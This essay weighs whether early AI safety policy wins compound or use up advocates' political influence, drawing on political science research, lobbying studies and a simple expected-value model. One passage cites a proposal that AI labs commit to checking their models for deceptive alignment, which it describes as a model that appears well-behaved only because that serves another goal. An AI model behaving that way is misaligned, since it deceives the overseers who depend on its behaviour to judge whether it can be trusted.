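# Do Early AI Safety Policy Wins Build Political Influence or Use It Up?

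## Two views of what a policy win does

Advocates of AI regulation want governments to set binding rules for the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They rarely have the votes for everything they want, so they must choose what to ask for first. If winning increases their political influence, they should seek small victories early, but if each fight uses some of it up, they should save it for the law that matters most.

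In September 2022, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that groups gain influence by winning, in *AI coordination needs clear wins*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. Hubinger wrote that many people treat influence as a limited resource to save for the decisive moment. Hubinger disagreed, because people who see a group change something come to believe it can change things, and that reputation is itself a form of influence. As evidence, Hubinger cited research on US presidents which found that success in Congress leads to more success.

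Political influence is the ability of a person or group to change what governments decide. Political capital is a metaphor that treats this ability as a stock, which its owner can earn, save, spend or lose. The political scientist Edward Banfield brought the idea into political theory in his 1961 book *Political Influence*, where he argued that a politician who spent the stock carelessly would soon be out of business. Hubinger holds the compounding view, which is that winning a policy fight increases the winner's influence in later fights. The depletion view is that a policy fight uses up influence, leaving less for later ones.

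American commentators have argued for years about whether presidents gain or lose political capital by winning big fights. Talking Points Memo's *Non-Linear* (2010), which appeared days after Barack Obama signed the health care law, says that big fights and wins "don't deplete political capital; they create it". The Atlantic's *No Presidential Greatness Without Spending Political Capital* says Obama won the same fight only after drawing heavily on his political capital. Both descriptions could be true, since a president can spend a great deal to pass a bill and get more back once it passes. The two views disagree about whether the president ends up with more capital than before the fight.

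Nobody can observe political capital directly. In Political Wire's *There's No Such Thing as Political Capital* (2013), the journalist Michael Hirsh calls the idea so poorly defined that presidents and pundits often get it wrong, and argues that politicians find out what they can do only by trying. The criticism has some force. An observer who infers capital from results will always find that winners had plenty and losers had run out, so no outcome could count against either view. Testing the two views requires measuring something more specific than "capital".

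### The conditions on compounding

Hubinger's argument holds only for groups that succeed. A failed attempt to use influence has the opposite effect, so Hubinger recommended starting with small but clear wins and working up to larger ones.

A reader commenting on a follow-up post added a further condition, that people must see the win and credit it to a particular group. In the post, Hubinger proposed a first win in which DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would commit to checking their models for deceptive alignment, where a model looks well-behaved only because looking so serves some other goal. Hubinger did not ask that the commitment be especially public or legally binding, a concession the reader called self-defeating. The audience could be other researchers, the managers of rival labs or just the employees of one lab, but the reader argued that the agreement would make nobody a winner unless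 that audience knew who had persuaded the companies. The reader thought nearly all the value of a first win would lie in the reputation it brought, but also wondered whether coordination itself could be the "winner", so that one success would make everyone readier to try the next.

Legislation makes the credit condition hard to meet. A bill carries its sponsors' names, and the organisations that worked on it will each claim a share. A coalition can also win while some of its members lose ground inside it. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, warns of something close to this: as AI politics draws in larger interests, the people whose main concern is safety may end up at the margins of their own side. (Anton Leicht writes about the politics of AI, and is the fullest critic of the early-wins strategy.)

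Another commenter under *AI coordination needs clear wins* combined the two views. A group that attempts something unusual risks some of its political capital. If it wins, it can get away with a wider range of things, and more powerful people start to listen. But if it immediately tries for something bigger, it will probably fail, because these new listeners don't yet accept its more ambitious ideas. It first has to argue with them and build support before it risks its position again. On this account, wins compound slowly, and a group can lose its gains by hurrying.

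A commenter in the same discussion, while making a different point, gave some evidence against Hubinger's view. When asked for a big success in AI safety coordination, the commenter could recall the 2015 open letter on research priorities, which had more than 8,000 signatures, but nothing of equal magnitude since. If that memory is fair, a very visible win did not lead to a larger one in seven years. But this is a single case, and signing a letter takes little commitment.

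Hubinger was writing about agreements between AI companies, so applying the argument to law takes some care. A handful of companies can agree in private, whereas a law needs majorities of elected officials, who face opponents with money and voters with other concerns, and it binds companies that never consented to it. Hubinger's evidence did come from legislation, which makes the argument easier to apply to law, but the wins in that evidence were by presidents. Presidents keep their office, their veto and their party after a defeat. An advocacy group has little besides its reputation, its allies and its money, so both a win and a loss might change its influence more than they would a president's.

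### The case for depletion

The depletion view holds that a policy fight uses up goodwill, allies' resources and officials' time. A legislator who casts a difficult vote for an advocate may feel that someone else should do the next favour. Allies who lent staff and money to one campaign have their own priorities. Even willing officials have little time, and a committee that works on one AI bill has less time for others. In March 2026 President Trump asked Congress for a national AI framework. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress' Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026) reported that by April lawmakers were returning to a calendar crowded with the Iran war, government funding and the approaching midterm elections.

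Opponents also learn from a fight. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that political spending on AI safety works somewhat like a thermostat: the more effort a concentrated, visible group puts in, the harder its opponents push back, and they can often cancel the effort for a fraction of its cost. But the essay also makes a small argument that influence compounds. The largest advocacy networks gain connections and a track record, which help them raise more money and grow larger. Leicht considers this a problem because it commits the whole movement to one group's tactics, but it is the same mechanism Hubinger described.

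Leicht's main statement of the rival view is an earlier piece, *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, written after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance disavowed "safety" as the theme of such meetings. Leicht grants that advocates had real successes in 2023, including Britain's AI Safety Institute and the international summit at Bletchley Park. In Leicht's account, these came when politicians knew they did not understand AI and welcomed any expert who could explain it. By 2025 politicians had formed opinions about both AI and the experts. Many Republicans associated AI safety with the Biden administration, and anyone could quickly look up which side an expert had taken on SB 1047, a hard-fought California bill on catastrophic risks from AI.

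Leicht therefore warns against "politically poisoned wins". The examples are strict enforcement of whatever safety rules survive in Europe, broad AI bills in US states, and alliances of convenience with groups that oppose AI for other reasons, such as environmentalists fighting data centres. Opponents can use the results of any such win against the safety movement later. If a state law drives three start-ups away, the movement gets the blame, and opponents cite the headlines in the next big fight. Leicht concludes that advocates should protect their political capital "at almost all costs", and might even gain by publicly distancing themselves from some of the bills people associate with them.

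Leicht's argument differs from the simpler claim that fighting uses up influence. In his essay, the damage depends on the kind of law an advocate wins and the allies they work with, so a popular win with respectable allies might do none. The argument also depends on the win being worth little in itself. Leicht thought it very unlikely that legislation in a state such as Texas would affect how the most advanced AI turns out. Someone who expects a state law to prevent real harm could accept everything else in the essay and still decide that the law is worth the damage. The essay is also a forecast, which describes how wins could do damage but doesn't measure how often they do.

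One group's policy fight may also use up another group's political capital. People who worry about AI's present harms, such as discrimination, and people who worry about future catastrophes often lobby the same officials. During the debate over SB 1047, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* of not seeing how the bill would hurt efforts against immediate dangers. The best case Lovely could construct was that the bill used up political capital that those efforts might have used. That worry makes sense only if the two camps share political capital. If each has its own reputation and its own allies in the legislature, one camp's campaign need not reduce the other's influence.

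### Four things a win can change

Much of the disagreement arises because "capital" can mean several things. A win can change the advocate's reputation, the law, how much attention the issue gets, and the strength of the opposition.

Reputation is what officials, donors and allies believe about an advocate's ability to deliver and the quality of their advice. Hubinger and Leicht both argue almost entirely in terms of reputation, but Hubinger expects a win to improve it, while Leicht expects a win to put it at risk because people remember who won and later hold the winner responsible for how the law worked out. The Hill's *Whole Hog Politics* suggests that the effect may depend on the audience. It argues that success adds to a president's capital with the public, but that capital inside Washington works more like a bank account, and a new president has the most leverage on arrival.

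A policy win changes the law regardless of who gets the credit. A statute may set up an agency with its own staff and budget, or require reports that later reveal a problem nobody had known about. Companies that have paid to comply may want their competitors to face the same rule. Legislators may also decide that they have dealt with the matter. A win that nobody noticed could therefore do nothing for an advocate's reputation and still make the next law easier or harder to pass.

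The two strategies conflict over attention. A win builds reputation only if people see it, but Leicht notes that cheap, technical measures can sometimes get through as part of what commentators call "Secret Congress", the bipartisan bills that pass because few people are watching. An advocate who publicises such a win to earn credit may lose the quiet that made it possible. Attention can also fall after a win, if reporters and officials move on to problems that still look unsolved.

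The opposition is the people who stand to lose, and their money and organisation. A first law can show them that the threat is real, and companies that had ignored the subject may hire lobbyists. The law can also divide opponents if some find it tolerable and stop fighting.

A single policy win can both help and hurt later efforts. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in 2023, and two participants in the discussion under *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a post on AI advocacy, disagreed about whether it had been wise. One thought that acting by presidential order, without Congress, had tended to reduce the chances of the further policies that safety required. The other had welcomed the order because it made safety evaluations at the labs more visible and made rules on training AI models a respectable subject of debate. Both could be right, because the order could have raised attention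 and hardened the opposition at the same time. Whether it helped overall depends on which effect was larger and which lasted.

No single kind of evidence covers all four effects. Statistics on presidents and lobbyists come nearest to measuring reputation, though they also reflect seats in Congress, money and personal connections. Studies of enacted laws track the law in force and the supporters and opponents it creates. Experiments can show whether a small measure makes people more or less willing to back a large one, but they usually survey members of the public, who don't face the donor pressure that a committee chair does. Research on political attention examines how briefly officials focus on an issue. The histories of climate, tobacco and gun policy mix all four effects together, as does the record of AI policy, which is also only a few years long.

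### How a US law passes

Much of the record on AI policy comes from the United States, where both Congress and the fifty states can make law on AI. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places federal law above state law, so a federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), Congress can write the override into a statute, or courts can infer it from the statute's structure and purpose. Courts infer it, for instance, when federal rules fill a whole field (as they do in nuclear safety), when nobody could obey both laws at once, or when Congress meant its rule as a limit that states may not exceed.

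Congress can therefore cancel a win that advocates secured in a state, and a weak federal law can leave them with less protection than they had before. How much they would lose depends on the wording. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a mid-2026 proposal from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. It would override only state rules aimed specifically at the development of AI models, and only for three years. States could still enforce their general laws and regulate how people offer and use AI systems once they are on the market.

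Passing a federal law is hard. A bill needs a majority in both the House and the Senate, and then the president's signature. A Senate minority can block most bills with a filibuster, because ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. Tax and spending bills can avoid the filibuster through a special budget procedure, but strict limits on their contents leave little room for safety rules. Democrats gained nine seats in the November 2026 elections and will control the new Senate, but they are four votes short of 60 (Mesa, 2026, *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*). President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

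Unless the Senate changes its rules, a federal AI law in the next two years needs at least four Republican senators even if every Democrat votes for it. It also needs either Trump's signature or many more Republican votes to override a veto. In a state where one party controls both the legislature and the governor's office, advocates can win with that party alone. But if that win makes their cause look partisan, they will have a harder time getting the other party's votes in Congress later.

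## Models of when influence grows and when it runs down

### Reputation as a bargaining tool

Richard Neustadt's 1960 book *Presidential Power* gives an early account of how one win can help bring about the next. Neustadt argued that presidents seldom get what they want by giving orders, because members of Congress and even agency heads have power of their own, so presidents have to bargain. The *Neustadt* page on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, quotes the book's conclusion on what presidents bargain with: the advantages of the office, such as signing bills and nominating officials; their reputation, meaning what people in Washington expect of their "ability and will" to use those advantages; and their standing with the public, as those same people perceive it.

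Reputation is the part of political influence most likely to compound. A senator considering opposing a bill has to guess whether the president will win anyway, and what the consequences of having opposed the president would be. After a few presidential victories, the safer guess is that the president will win again, so the senator asks for something in return for a yes vote instead of fighting. The president then wins more easily, and the reputation grows. Neustadt therefore thought that any president who valued power would start the term with "vivid demonstrations of his tenacity and skill" (quoted in Cohen, Bond and Fleisher 2013, *Placing Presidential-Congressional Relations in Context*).

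This account assumes that the president keeps dealing with the same people and that they remember how earlier fights ended. It allows for fights that don't add to influence, and Neustadt wrote that presidents can also dissipate their power through their choices. According to the Wikisum notes, an isolated failure does little harm but a pattern of failures weakens a president, so the damage from a loss depends on the president's earlier record.

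Jimmy Carter tried a demonstration of this kind in 1977, when he cut a number of water projects from the budget. His budget director, Bert Lance, later said the intention was to show Congress who was in charge. According to Pfiffner (1988), in *The President's Legislative Agenda*, the cuts angered both the members who had projects and those who hoped for them, and Carter lost when the Senate attached the projects to an economic bill the administration wanted. The Carter aide Stuart Eizenstat doubted that Carter's image ever recovered from some of those early mistakes. Pfiffner thinks Carter would probably have done better without them, but concedes that there is no way to prove it.

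Other scholars doubt that persuasion matters much. *Potential of Presidential Leadership* (White House Transition Project, 2020) argues that a president's power to change policy "rarely if ever depends on the power to persuade", and that presidents succeed by recognising openings that already exist and using them well. If that is right, a run of wins mainly shows that conditions were favourable, and the early wins need not have caused the later ones. An advocate who credited those wins to reputation could enter a hard fight with much less support than expected. Waterman's *The initiator or responder in chief* (2024) adds that persuasion is far harder today than in the 1960s.

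### Influence that falls with time

Paul Light's *The President's Agenda* (1982) gives a version of the depletion view in which saving influence is a mistake. Light described two opposing cycles over a president's term. As Rutledge (2009) explains in *Agenda Setting and Presidential Power in the United States*, presidents get better at the job with experience, but over the same period they lose influence as they lose the support of the public and then of Congress.

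Pfiffner, citing Light, reports that from 1960 to 1980, 72 percent of the proposals presidents introduced between January and March of their first year eventually passed, compared with 39 percent of those introduced from April to June and 25 percent of those from July to September. Some of this drop probably occurs because presidents send Congress their most fully prepared and popular proposals first, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of delay alone.

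Lyndon Johnson described the same decline as president: "Every day I lose a little more political capital." He responded by pushing for as much as possible before the stalemate he expected. In Light's account, difficult decisions use up a president's influence. Even a president who avoided every fight would lose much of it, though, because popularity tends to peak early and members of Congress soon turn to the midterm elections.

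An advocacy group has no fixed term, so this part of Light's account fits it less well. The nearest equivalent may be the months after a new government takes office or after an accident puts a problem in the news. The learning cycle fits better, because a group can spend ten years getting better at lobbying. But Carter's experience suggests that people may remember a group's first mistakes even after it has corrected them.

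### Small wins

Neustadt's vivid demonstrations could be large or small. The psychologist Karl Weick argued for small ones in *Small Wins* (1984), which defines a small win as "a concrete, complete, implemented outcome of moderate importance".

Advocates often describe a problem as enormous to get people to act. Weick argues that this can leave people too agitated to deal with it, because highly agitated people notice less and fall back on whatever they learned first. A smaller problem lets them think more clearly and try something new.

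The rest of Weick's argument is political. A small win brings a group more resources and new allies with their own solutions, so it can attempt something slightly larger. The losers are more willing to accept the result because they have lost little. Opponents may also overlook small wins, especially if these are scattered across many places. Big wins make the next win harder because they "evoke big countermeasures" and raise expectations.

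Weick's best political example is the US Environmental Protection Agency. Its first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, had a mandate to clean up every part of the environment, and air pollution was the most visible problem. Ruckelshaus started with water pollution instead, because an obscure 80-year-old law allowed the agency to sue cities over it. On the agency's first day he announced lawsuits against five major cities, and a long series of successes built on the quick progress that followed.

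Small attempts are also cheap to lose. Weick compares them to miniature experiments, which reveal where resistance lies before much is at stake.

The paper is weak evidence because Weick mostly chose cases that had worked, so they don't show how many small wins led nowhere. One of his examples also raises doubt about whether easy wins help with hard ones. Under coach Chuck Noll, the Pittsburgh Steelers had won 59 of 60 games against teams with losing records, but only 29 of 55 against teams with winning records. Weick argues that the team became great by reliably winning the easy games, but those wins had not made it much better than even against strong teams. Football is a loose analogy for politics, but an advocate who hopes to work up from minor bills to a major one needs the earlier wins to improve the major bill's chances.

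Weick warns that a group cannot plan a series of small wins carefully enough to reach a particular major change. Each win changes the situation, so the next problem the group can solve is seldom the next logical step towards its goal. This matters more to advocates who want a specific law than to those who would accept any movement in the right direction.

### Increasing returns

Economists use the term "increasing returns" for processes in which each step along a path makes the next step along it more likely. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that politics is especially prone to them. He illustrates the idea with an urn containing one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The chance of drawing red starts at one half, rises to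 two thirds if the first ball is red, and reaches three quarters if the second is red too. The mix eventually settles, because each new ball changes the proportions less, but nobody can predict the final mix at the start. It depends heavily on the first few draws, which are mostly luck.

Pierson takes from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that produce this pattern: high start-up costs, learning through practice, benefits that increase as other people join, and a need to back the likely winner. Advocacy meets all of them to some degree. A group has to set up an office and learn how committees work before it can achieve much, but it can use both again for the next bill. Donors and legislators would rather join a coalition that they expect others to join. Pierson adds a source of increasing returns that has no close parallel in markets. People who hold political authority can use it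 to change the rules in their favour, so a small lead in resources can become a large one.

The urn model leaves out most of what worries people who hold the depletion view. Drawing a ball uses nothing up, and no opponent removes any. Pierson acknowledges that an early step can provoke a reaction in the other direction, but he excludes such cases from his definition to keep the concept clear. He also says that not all of political life has increasing returns.

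Increasing returns also help whichever side moves first. If AI companies win an early federal law that overrides state rules, their lead could grow the way safety advocates hope their own would.

The LessWrong writer Raemon turned compounding into a general rule for strategy in *Compounding Resource X*, a post that followed Hubinger's by a few months. The rule is that people facing a problem too complicated to plan all the way through should look for a resource that compounds and that would let them win if they had a lot of it. In chess, control of the centre of the board is one such resource. For AI safety, Raemon suggests good habits of thought that researchers keep testing against reality, and "coordination capital", which covers the skills, relationships and incentives that let a group act together.

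Raemon bases the case for compounding on arithmetic. Suppose a group has 10 units of some resource and needs a million within ten years. It could add 100,000 a year, or somehow acquire the whole amount at the last moment, but groups that start small usually need growth that builds on itself. In this example, the resource would have to more than triple every year. The units are metaphorical, but the example shows how fast a group with little influence must grow to meet a short deadline.

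Coordination capital can grow as people come to trust a group's projects, as outsiders copy strategies that seem to work, and as new institutions make further cooperation easier. But Raemon also says that efforts to get government regulation may interfere with efforts to get AI companies to reach agreements with little government involvement, and vice versa, and that coordinated action is more likely to create losers, who may organise against it. Raemon calls the post a rough sketch and relies on Hubinger for the claim that political influence compounds, so the post offers a useful way to think about that claim but no independent evidence for it.

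### A simple model of one campaign

These accounts disagree about how much a win brings, what a fight costs and how strongly opponents respond. A simple model can keep those quantities apart. Suppose that a campaign costs an advocate *c* units of influence whatever happens, through favours and allies' patience. It succeeds with probability *p*. A win adds *g* units and a failure takes away *l*. Opponents respond in either case, for instance by hiring lobbyists, and this takes away another *b*. The expected change in influence is then

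*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l* − *c* − *b*

Influence grows on average only if *p* is greater than (*l* + *c* + *b*) / (*g* + *l*). The numbers in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured influence in units like these.

| Campaign | *g* | *l* | *c* | *b* | Change after a win | Change after a loss | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, mild opposition | 12 | 10 | 3 | 2 | +7 | −15 | about 0.68 |
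| Large, strong opposition | 12 | 10 | 3 | 6 | +3 | −19 | about 0.86 |
| Small, no opposition | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +3 | −4 | about 0.57 |

When opposition is strong, winning the large campaign adds no more influence than winning the small one, but losing it loses almost five times as much influence as losing the small one. If Weick is right that big wins provoke big countermeasures, *b* rises with the size of the campaign, and large campaigns will often resemble the middle row.

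The compounding and depletion views are both special cases of this model. A win leaves the advocate with more influence than before if *g* is greater than *c* + *b*, as Hubinger expects, and with less if *g* is smaller than *c* + *b*, even when victory was certain. In the large campaign, a win reduces influence once *b* passes 9. Leicht's "politically poisoned wins" are cases where *g* is small or negative because opponents blame the winner for how the law turned out.

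The penalty for failure, *l*, affects how confident an advocate should be before starting a campaign, but not which of the two cases applies. Evidence that winners gain influence is therefore not enough to justify a campaign that might well fail.

A new organisation has good reason to start with small campaigns even when a large one offers a better average return. With an 80 percent chance of success, the large campaign with mild opposition gains 2.6 units on average and the small one gains 1.6. But a group that starts with 12 units has a one-in-five chance of losing everything in the large campaign, whereas it could lose two small ones and still have 4 units left.

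So far the model treats each campaign as separate, which leaves out the central feature of Pierson's urn, that each result changes the odds of the next. Suppose a group plans two large campaigns against mild opposition, each with a 70 percent chance of success and an average gain of 0.4 units. Now suppose that winning the first raises the chance of winning the second to 80 percent, and losing it lowers the chance to 60 percent. The second campaign is then worth an average of 2.6 units after a win and −1.8 after a loss. If the group plans to drop the second campaign after losing the first, it can expect the second to add about 1.8 units on average, more than four times what it would add if the campaigns were separate. Much of the benefit comes from being able to stop, which is harder for a group that has promised its donors a particular law.

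### Saving influence for a deadline

Whether an advocate should save influence for a decisive vote depends partly on how much is lost by waiting. A group that starts with 20 units and loses 15 percent a year will have about 12 after three years and 9 after five. Johnson's remark suggests that presidents lose influence quickly. An advocacy group can also lose influence as its contacts leave office and people forget its past wins, but its staff may become more skilled in the meantime.

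A campaign may also use up influence well before it brings any in. Suppose the large campaign with mild opposition uses 5 units immediately, but the 12 units from winning take two years to arrive, because allies need time to join and the law needs time to work. If the decisive vote comes next year, the group will have 5 fewer units at that vote even if it wins now. If the vote is five years away, the same campaign could by then have brought in more influence than it used. So people who agree about everything else in the model can still disagree about strategy if some expect governments to settle the main rules for advanced AI within a year or two and others expect it to take a decade.

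A short deadline doesn't always favour saving influence, though. Pierson points out that in a process with increasing returns, an event that would have mattered a great deal early on may have no effect if it comes too late. If the first AI laws set the pattern for later ones, the decisive choice may be happening now, and influence saved for a later vote may achieve very little. Advocates also can't be sure of recognising the decisive moment, so those who save everything for one vote run a large risk of choosing the wrong one.

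Politicians have their own deadlines. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of Social Security, the public pension system. Pierson quotes Stockman's refusal to waste "a lot of political capital on some other guy's problem" in 2010. An advocate thinking about the next ten years of AI has to work through officials who may be thinking about the next election. A senator whose vote the advocate needs could see only a political loss in a campaign that would benefit the advocate in the long run.

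The calculations so far count only influence, but advocates want influence so they can get policies passed. If the law is worth *V* in the same units, then *pV* also counts as a benefit. At even odds, the large campaign with mild opposition loses 4 units of influence on average. If *V* is 10, it also brings an expected 5 units of policy value, so it is still worth fighting. In the last decisive fight, only the policy matters because influence has no later use. For a symbolic law, *V* is close to zero, so the case for it depends almost entirely on the influence it brings. If a weak law would block a better one, *V* is negative, and an advocate could gain influence and still end up worse off.

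There is evidence for some of these quantities, but none of it is in the model's units. Statistics on presidents and lobbyists bear on *g* and *l*. Studies of enacted laws help show whether *g* lasts, and experiments help show whether a small win changes *p* for a larger campaign. Opponents' spending gives a rough idea of *b*, and research on political attention can help estimate the rate of decay. The date of the decisive choice is much harder to study, because it depends on how quickly AI advances and when governments respond.

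## Statistics on presidents and lobbyists

In arguing for early wins, Hubinger treats it as well established that presidents who succeed in Congress go on to succeed again. Political scientists have tested parts of this idea for decades, but most asked the slightly different question of whether popular presidents win more votes in Congress. One win can lead to another in this way only if it makes the president look stronger or become more popular, and that then changes how Congress votes. Most of the evidence is about the second step.

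### Cause and effect

Approval and success could rise together because members of Congress go along with a president whom voters like, because voters like a president who gets things done, or because a growing economy helps with both.

Presidents also choose which bills to take a position on, so their success rate can rise without their influence growing. Suppose a president takes a position on 100 bills in one year and wins on 60. If the president takes a position on only 40 safe bills the next year and wins on 36, the success rate rises from 60 to 90 percent, even though the president has won on fewer bills.

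In 1985, Douglas Rivers and Nancy Rose found that the more a president asks for, the lower the chance of winning any one vote. If popular presidents use their prestige to ask for more, a simple comparison of approval and success will understate how much popularity helps. To try to correct for this, Rivers and Rose treated the number of requests as a choice and estimated it together with the president's success. They estimated that one more percentage point of approval increased legislative success by about one percent.

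In *The Best of Times and the Worst of Times*, Franklin and Fix (2016) doubt that this matters much, because Congress passes so few significant bills each year. But approval can move by 20 or 30 points during a presidency, which would matter a lot at the rate Rivers and Rose found.

### Popularity and votes in Congress

Later researchers mostly found smaller effects. Bond and Fleisher (1990), in *The President in the Legislative Arena*, analysed votes in Congress from 1953 to 1984 and found that presidents' success depended much more on the partisan and ideological makeup of Congress than on their popularity or bargaining ability. They also found that popularity won presidents more support from their own party but less from everyone else, so a president facing a hostile majority might gain nothing from it.

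In 1995 Kenneth Collier and Terry Sullivan tested whether approval helps presidents change the positions that members of Congress take on legislation, and found no effect. Changes in position are a better measure of influence than wins, since many members would have voted with the president anyway. Covington and Kinney (1999) found that approval made a proposal more likely to reach the floor of the House or Senate but no more likely to win there. According to *Constituent Approval and Presidential Support*, one study even found that higher approval went with less support.

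Canes-Wrone and de Marchi (2002), in *Presidential Approval and Legislative Success*, thought these studies had conflicting results because they mixed different kinds of bill. A member of Congress might follow a popular president because high approval suggests that voters want the president's policies, or because a popular president can change voters' minds. Neither reason applies if voters aren't paying attention, and both are weak if voters already hold firm opinions. Popularity should therefore help only with bills that are prominent enough for voters to notice and complicated enough that many haven't formed firm opinions.

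They tested this on 208 House votes between 1989 and 2000, under George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton. They measured prominence by counting articles about each bill in 36 newspapers. They treated regulatory subjects such as finance, energy and trade as complex, and social ones such as abortion, crime and gun control as simple. Across all 208 votes, approval had no detectable effect on the president's chance of winning. On the 67 votes about complex and prominent bills, ten more points of approval raised that chance by 16 percent.

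This would explain why a majority of the House voted against Bush's anti-crime bill in 1991, even though his approval had reached 89 percent after the Gulf War and his aides had called the bill a keystone of his agenda. Most voters had already made up their minds about crime.

The 16 percent figure has a wide margin of error, from roughly 3 to 29 percent. The same statistical model implies that one more percentage point of House seats for the president's party, or about four seats, was worth as much as ten points of approval. This comparison rests on only six Congresses because the number of seats barely changes between elections. It does fit what Bond and Fleisher found over a longer period.

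A bill to regulate frontier AI would probably count as complex under this definition. If it were also in the news, a popular president's support could help it. But advocates couldn't tell from that whether the president's earlier wins, or their own, had made the bill easier to pass.

Franklin and Fix studied presidents' yearly success rates in Congress from 1954 to 2011. A president's success rate was lower in a chamber the other party controlled, by about 32 percentage points in the House and about 19 in the Senate. The House gap widened as the parties voted more consistently as blocs. The president's approval rating made almost no difference. Lyndon Johnson and Ronald Reagan, both famous for their skill with Congress, did no better than the model predicted for any president in their circumstances.

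If wins compounded over a presidency, presidents should do better as their terms go on. Franklin and Fix found signs of the opposite. Success rates were about 7 points higher in the House and 5 points higher in the Senate in a president's first year, and about 7 points lower in the Senate in the last two years of a second term. The first-year estimates are only borderline significant, and new presidents may simply start with their easiest proposals. The model also corrects for the tendency of one year's unexplained success to resemble the next year's. Someone testing the compounding view would want to measure that tendency, though most researchers consider it a nuisance.

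*Success in Congress and Perceptions of Presidential Strength* (2015), a chapter in Jeffrey Cohen's book *Presidential Leadership in Public Opinion*, comes closer to Hubinger's claim. It tests whether winning votes in Congress makes the public see a president as strong. Cohen expected a large effect because the news heavily covers presidents' dealings with Congress. One reviewer credits Cohen with showing that perceptions of leadership help presidents both in Congress and at later elections. If both effects are real, wins can lead to more wins through public opinion. But two small effects combine into a very small one, so a president might need a great many wins to gain a single extra vote. A president whose party has a large majority will also win often and look strong, even if neither causes the other.

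### Trump in 2017 and 2025

Lee (2026), in *Political Leverage and Legislative Strategy*, compared the first years of Donald Trump's two terms. Republicans held both chambers of Congress each time, but their House seats fell from 241 in 2017 to 220 in 2025, while their Senate seats rose from 52 to 53. Trump's average approval was 3.3 points higher in the first half of 2025, almost entirely because his approval rose among Republican voters.

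In all of 2017 and 2018, Republicans passed only one major law on a party-line vote, a tax cut. By July 4, 2025, they had passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, a 940-page law that made that tax cut permanent, cut Medicaid and greatly expanded immigration enforcement. By the end of that summer, Trump had also signed laws on migrant detention and cryptocurrency, and a $9.4 billion package of spending cuts.

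Lee attributes most of the difference to Trump's hold on his party. In 2017, 23 House Republicans represented districts that Trump had lost, compared with only three in 2025. Speaker Mike Johnson owed his position largely to Trump, whereas his predecessor Paul Ryan had not. Between the two terms, Republicans who opposed Trump on prominent issues were also more likely than others to face primary challengers and lose their party's nomination. So when Johnson forced a vote on the bill, members of the hardline House Freedom Caucus voted for it after denouncing it.

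This is some of the best evidence that a reputation can build up over time and bring results that seats and approval ratings don't predict. But Trump built his by winning elections and helping to end the careers of Republicans who opposed him, and hardly at all by passing laws. He had only one major legislative win in his first two years, after the attempt to repeal Obamacare failed. Luck and timing helped too. Three Republican senators voted against the party's main bill in both 2017 and 2025, which sank the repeal when there were 52 Republicans but not the 2025 bill when there were 53. The 2017 tax cuts were also about to expire, which gave Republicans a strong reason to agree on something.

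Lee thought it unlikely that the same Congress would pass another bill this way. *The Sandcastle Presidency*, a Wake Up To Politics newsletter, goes further and describes Trump's political capital as used up, because his net approval fell from +11.7 to −14.4 points while he gained only one major law. But presidents usually become less popular over their first year, so much of the fall might have happened without the law.

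The comparison also depends on how one measures success. The two years look similar in Roll Call's *vote studies 2025 sets new mark for partisanship on capitol hill* (2026), which reports that Senate Republicans won 93.7 percent of the votes that split the parties in 2025 and 89.7 percent in 2017. AlterNet's *GOP 'has little to show' after a year of complete government control* counts bills instead, and 2025 looks much less productive than 2017, when 97 bills passed both chambers. The only Senate majority to win a larger share of party-splitting votes than Republicans did in 2025 was the Democratic majority of 2024, which won 94.5 percent and then lost the chamber in that November's elections.

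It is therefore not well established that one legislative win helps a president get another. These studies can't separate the effect of an earlier win from the conditions that made it possible. They do support the more limited claim that presidents win when their party has enough seats, and that popularity can help with some bills.

### Who wins when groups lobby

Interest groups resemble AI safety advocates more closely than presidents do. Studies of lobbying often start from famous fights, which can make lobbyists look more powerful than they are. For *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) instead picked organisations at random from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had worked on. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, ranging from trade with China to how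 much Medicaid pays for social workers in nursing facilities. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

On most issues nothing happened. Policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four.

Money was a poor predictor of which side won. The side that spent more on lobbying won 52 percent of the time, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions won 47 percent. Rich and poor groups often joined the same side, and well-funded campaigns tended to attract well-funded opponents. But money did help when one side had far more of it. Policy changed on five of the 12 issues where those seeking change had a large advantage in resources, and on one of the seven where defenders of existing policy did. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources account for under five percent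 of the variation in whether campaigns succeeded.

Defenders of existing policy have several advantages. Challengers must get officials to pay attention and then win at every stage where someone could stop a bill, while defenders need to stop it only once. Defenders nearly always unite behind the status quo, but on 22 of the issues, those who wanted change split into rival camps. Existing policy also tends to reflect what powerful groups won earlier, so they may have little left to ask for. Baumgartner and colleagues offer this as one reason money seems to matter so little.

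The White House made a bigger difference than money. Policy changed significantly within two years on seven of the 12 issues where the administration pushed for change, but on only one of the 18 where it defended existing policy. Administrations also choose which issues to take up, so some of this gap may come from backing proposals that were likely to succeed anyway.

### Do a group's past wins predict later ones?

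No study seems to have tracked advocacy groups across campaigns to measure whether winning one improves their chances in the next. In *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the 98 issues to check whether the original winners are still the winners. This can show whether wins last, but a group could keep an old win for 20 years and still lose every new campaign.

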